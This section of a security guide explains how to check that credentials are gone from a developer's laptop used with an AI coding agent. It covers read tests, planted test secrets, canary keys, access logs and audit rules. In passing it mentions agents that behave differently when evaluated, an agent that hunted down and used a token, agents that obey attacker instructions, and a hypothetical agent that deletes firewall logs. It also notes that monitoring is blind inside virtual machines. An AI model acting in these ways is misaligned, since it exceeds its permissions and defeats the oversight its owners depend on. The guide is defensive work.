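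The developer should have the agent run the script as an ordinary shell command, in the project and with the settings she uses every day. It is also worth running it in her own terminal, which tests her access instead of the agent's. If a path opens for her but not for the agent, the file is still there and only a block keeps the agent out, so the agent will gain access if someone loosens the settings. If the path opens for neither, the file has probably been removed.

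Asking the agent whether it can read `~/.ssh` is a much worse test than running the script, because the model may decline to read files it can access. According to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and others, 2026), agents may also behave differently when being evaluated. Jha and colleagues found that most defenses for coding agents rely on the model's judgement. With the script, that judgement affects only whether the script runs.

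The script's results don't apply to the parts of Claude Code that run outside its sandbox, such as the file-reading tool. To test that tool more safely, the developer can create a spare user account with the same settings, put fake files at the same paths, and ask the agent to open them with the tool. If she tested with her real SSH key and the block failed, the key would go to the model provider.

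The list of variables can reveal access that doesn't depend on a readable secret. For example, `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` holds the location of the program that signs SSH logins, so an AI agent with this variable may be able to log in to servers even if it can't read `~/.ssh`. The read test should end with a few harmless access checks, such as `ssh-add -l`, which lists the SSH keys available for signing, and `aws sts get-caller-identity`, which prints the AWS account and user. If the AWS command succeeds, the agent can act as that user, even if the script reported that `~/.aws` was unreadable.

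A good result applies only to the listed paths, on that day, with those settings and that version of the agent. It doesn't cover a password embedded in a program file that the agent has to read for its work, and it doesn't show that the data has left the disk. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle card payments, warns that most operating systems let people recover deleted data, and recommends special erasing tools for media that held card details. An agent with ordinary rights normally can't read the raw disk, so recoverable credentials matter mainly if the agent has administrator rights or the laptop changes hands, and revoking them makes them useless in both cases.

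Settings and versions change, so the test is more useful if it runs on a schedule rather than once. OpenAI plans something similar for its research systems, using automated probes to test regularly whether its controls work.

### Planting test secrets

A scan that finds nothing is convincing only if the scanner would have found any secrets that remained. To measure how well it detects secrets, a colleague hides 20 fake ones on the machine and records where each one is, without telling the person running the scan. GitGuardian tested an agent the same way.

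Suppose the scanner finds 17 of the 20. Its estimated recall is 17/20, or 85%. Twenty is a small sample, though, so the estimate needs a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true recall in about 95% of such tests. The usual quick formula gives 0.85 ± 0.16, or 69% to 101%, and no scanner can find 101% of the secrets. Wilson's formula works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

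Here p is the share of planted secrets that the scanner found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval is (0.946 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or about 64% to 95%.

A scanner that finds 17 of 20 planted secrets has an estimated recall of 85%, with a confidence interval of about 64–95%. If the same scanner reported 34 real secrets on a machine, a recall of 85% implies 34 / 0.85 = 40 in total, so six are still hidden, but the interval allows for anywhere from about two to about 19. Planting 100 secrets and finding 85 would narrow the interval to 77–91%, about half the width, for five times the work. Even if the scanner had found all 20, its true recall could be as low as 84%.

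The interval allows only for chance. It doesn't help if the planted secrets are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose 12 of the 20 were keys with a vendor's format and eight were passwords typed into commands. The scanner found all 12 keys but only five of the passwords, or 62.5%. If passwords make up 70% of the real secrets on the machine, the expected recall is:

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 62.5% ≈ 74%

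A colleague who had planted 20 AWS keys would probably have reported 100%.

The seeds should therefore match the real secrets in type and location, with some in shell history, transcripts and old commits. The inventory is a biased guide to the right mix because it omits the types of secret that the scanner misses. Reading one or two transcripts and settings files by hand shows the mix better.

Fake credentials planted to test a scanner need some care to make. Scanners often ignore well-known sample keys, and some services build a checksum into their tokens, so a scanner that checks it will reject a made-up token. A scanner set to show only verified findings will hide every planted fake.

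Planting seeds has an advantage over the estimate from two scanners' overlap, because somebody knows which secrets the scan should find. But somebody has to think of the hiding places, and a secret in a place that nobody thought of affects neither estimate. Afterwards, the colleague has to delete every seed, because an agent that finds one may try to use it and the next scan will report it as a real secret.

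### Canary credentials

A company can set up a canary credential by creating a real AWS key for a user with no permissions, in an account that sends an alert whenever the key appears in a request. The alert gives the time, the network address and the attempted action. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among the detection measures it is adding.

The developer could put a canary in `~/.aws/credentials`, where an agent or a thief would look early. It needs its own profile name, because AWS tools use the default profile unless she specifies another, and her own commands would set off the alarm if the canary were there. She also has to enter it in the inventory, or the next person to clean the laptop will delete it.

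An alert is strong evidence that someone or something found the file and tried the key. The lack of an alert is much weaker evidence that the file went unread, because a canary detects only use of the key. An agent can print the whole file, which sends the contents to the model provider, without triggering an alert. In GitGuardian's test, the model found most of the planted credentials but declined to use them, so canaries would not have triggered. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, went looking for a token and used one. A canary might have attracted it and triggered an alert, but the agent could then have tried the next token it found.

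A canary string, a unique piece of text with no function, can sometimes show whether an agent has read a file. Someone adds it to the file and later searches for it in places where it shouldn't be. When staff at Anthropic discussed a working attack prompt in their internal chat, one of them pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat. Anthropic then added a canary string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. A company can do the same with credential files if its traffic to model providers passes through a gateway it controls. Roleke's experiment, in which a proxy logged every message to the providers, was essentially this test. The test misses traffic that bypasses the gateway and text that the agent has changed.

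### Access logs and their blind spots

The operating system can record each time a program opens a file. On Linux, an administrator can watch one file with this command:

`auditctl -w /home/dev/.aws/credentials -p r -k credential-read`

The log then shows the time, program and user for every read. Since the agent runs as the developer, the user's name doesn't show which of them read the file. An investigator has to trace the program that opened the file, perhaps `cat`, back to the program that started it.

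Access logs are most useful before the removal, when two weeks of entries will show most of the programs that depend on the file, including forgotten scripts. After the removal, a log that also records failed attempts shows which programs still try to open the file.

A log entry for a read looks much the same whether `cat` printed the secret for the model or the AWS program only signed a request with it. Anthropic makes a related point about agents that have followed an attacker's instructions, where the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A lack of entries is evidence only for the watched files and the period since someone switched the log on, so it can't rule out earlier reads of a key that had already been on the disk for two years.

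Companies often rely on endpoint monitoring, software on each computer that checks programs for signs of an attack, but it can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine such as Claude Cowork's. An auditor may therefore get less evidence from a machine that isolates its agent well than from one that doesn't.

An administrator can run a logger inside the virtual machine, but an agent with enough rights there could alter the log. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents in areas where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Its guidance describes a hypothetical case where an agent with wide write access obeys a request to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs".

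### Confirmation from the issuer

Only the issuer can confirm that a credential has stopped working. The developer can check by trying the old credential, as GitHub did during its own clean-up, or by looking it up in the issuer's list of active keys. The list is usually better because she doesn't need to keep the old secret for a test. For the AWS key, the record can give the key's ID, which isn't secret, and the date its status changed.

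If she tests the old credential, she should also send the same request with a working credential from the same computer. Otherwise, she could mistake a blocked network connection for a successful revocation. She has to test the old PostgreSQL user with a new login attempt.

Confirming that a credential no longer works doesn't cover any others it may have produced. Temporary AWS credentials obtained with the old key can outlive it. A web service's users may also stay logged in after someone changes the service's password. For each revocation, the person in charge should find out from the issuer or its documentation whether existing sessions end too. If they don't, the record should state when the last one expires.

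For a known credential, the issuer's confirmation is the most valuable of these checks, but it doesn't help with credentials nobody has found, so the search still matters.

### What auditors ask for

The rules that auditors apply to stored credentials are older than coding agents. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists safeguards for government systems and for others that adopt it. Control IA-5(7) requires organisations to keep unencrypted static authenticators, such as fixed passwords and keys, out of applications and other static storage.

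NIST counts an authenticator as unencrypted if a program uses it in the form in which it is stored. Docker's `config.json` can contain a registry login in Base64, an encoding that looks scrambled but that anyone can reverse. Docker sends the login to the registry in that same form, so by NIST's rule the file holds an unencrypted credential.

NIST gives access scripts and function keys as examples of static storage but doesn't define the term in detail. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, is stricter. Under its extra guidance, reproduced in Cloudaware's *IA-5(7) No Embedded Unencrypted Static Authenticators (M)(H)*, any storage is static if an unencrypted password stays there longer than the login takes. An agent's transcript with a pasted password would break that rule, although the guidance doesn't mention transcripts.

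Another control in the NIST catalogue, CM-12, requires organisations to choose kinds of information and document where each is stored, who has access to it, and when its location changes. An organisation that chose credentials would have to keep much the same inventory that a clean-up needs.

The payment card standard is more specific and narrower. Requirement 8.6.2 forbids companies to write certain passwords into scripts, configuration files or their own source code. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, the rule covers passwords for application and system accounts that a person could also use to log in directly. Companies had to comply after 31 March 2025. To check compliance, an assessor interviews staff, reads the development procedures and then examines the files. Requirement 8.6.3 also requires companies to change these passwords periodically and whenever they suspect a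 compromise.

The table applies both rules to secrets from the developer's laptop, assuming that each rule covers her company and that the laptop is in scope for the card standard.

| Secret | NIST IA-5(7) | PCI DSS 8.6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Database password in `.env` | Covered | Covered if a person can log in with that account |
| GitHub token in `.mcp.json` | Covered | Not covered, since it isn't a password |
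| Password in an approved command in `.claude/settings.local.json` | Covered | Probably covered, as this is a configuration file |
| Password in a session transcript | Covered under FedRAMP's guidance | Not one of the listed kinds of file |
| Temporary AWS credentials in a cache | Unclear, since they expire | Not covered |

Neither rule mentions AI agents. The payment card standard defines interactive login as something a person does, and requires companies to trace every action in such a session to an individual. It doesn't cover an agent that finds an application's password and logs in with it, though an assessor could reasonably treat the agent's actions as the developer's. More importantly, both rules concern where a secret is stored, not whether an agent can read it, so a company can satisfy the payment card rule even if its agent's configuration file contains a live GitHub token.

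Newer guidance does address agents. CISA (2026), the US government's cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part. The steps it lists to take before introducing agents include replacing static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends regular penetration tests of agents' behavior and several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

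These are recommendations, so a company fails an audit over them only if it or a customer has adopted them as requirements. They also give an auditor little to test, because the guidance has no procedure for finding the credential files already on a machine or for checking that someone has removed them.

NIST is preparing overlays, which are sets of security controls chosen from its catalogue and adapted to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) got its name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary. Its five proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. NIST has so far published an outline only for predictive AI, so auditors can't yet use the overlays to assess a coding agent.

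OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, comes closest to describing how credentials return to a cleaned machine. Its top ten for agentic applications includes identity and privilege abuse. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes one pattern in which an agent stores credentials or session data that later sessions misuse. Aikido gives the example of SSH keys in an agent's memory, and recommends short-lived credentials and permissions limited to one task. The list helps a company decide what to look for, but it doesn't provide a test for whether a laptop is clean. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies on the security of coding with AI, and name shared assessment methods as one of eleven problems that researchers still have to solve.

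### A record for one machine

There is no agreed test, so a company has to decide what evidence to keep. The record below is for the developer's laptop, and its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine and date | Laptop LT-0147, 4 December 2026; a member of the security team did the check, not the laptop's owner |
| Scope | Home directory; two projects with full Git history; the agent's environment variables |
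| Left out | Container images and backups |
| Tools and versions | Gitleaks 8.30.0; TruffleHog 3.95.0 with live checks off; exact-value search; Claude Code 2.1.300 |
| Seed test | Found 17 of 20 (95% interval 64–95%); missed three typed passwords |
| Findings | Database password in one transcript and one settings file; no trace of the four original secrets |
| Read test | 4 of 62 paths open: shell history, transcripts, AWS login cache, and `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds only the canary |
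| Revocations | Old AWS key deleted 4 December; GitHub token rejected (401) 1 December; live payment key revoked 26 November; old database user deleted 1 December; pasted password replaced 4 December |
| Exceptions | Agent can use the test payment key and development database through the launcher; team lead accepts this until 31 March 2027 |
| Next check | Scan and read test 11 December 2026; new seed test in March 2027 |

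The entries for exceptions and for what the check left out deserve the most attention, because they show where a credential could still be. Each exception needs an expiry date and a person's name or role, or it becomes permanent. A later scan with better rules may find old secrets, and without the recorded tool versions nobody can tell whether the laptop or the scanner has changed.

Like the inventory, the record leaves out the secrets, but it would still be fairly useful to an intruder because it lists the paths that open and the places nobody has searched. The company should store it off the laptop, where the agent can't reach it.

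### Three measures to track

Three measures are more informative than the total number of findings, which goes up when a scanner improves and down when people stop scanning.

One measure is the share of planted secrets that the scanner finds. A single laptop gives a poor estimate, but a company can pool results from similar machines. If it plants 20 secrets on each of ten machines and the scanner finds 170 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval narrows to 79–89%. If the colleague who plants the secrets keeps up with how and where people store real ones, a falling share suggests that people have started using new places or forms.

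Another measure is the number of new secrets found per machine per week since the previous check. It shows how fast credentials return and whether a remedy, such as a shared ignore rule or scheduled clearing, is working. It should appear next to the scanner's recall, because the number also falls when the scanner misses more secrets.

The third measure is the time from finding a credential to the issuer's confirmation that it no longer works. Companies usually report the median, which can hide the slow cases that matter. In GitHub's clean-up, most alerts closed within days, so the median would have looked excellent even though the hardest cases took months. The age of the oldest credential still awaiting revocation should therefore appear beside the median.
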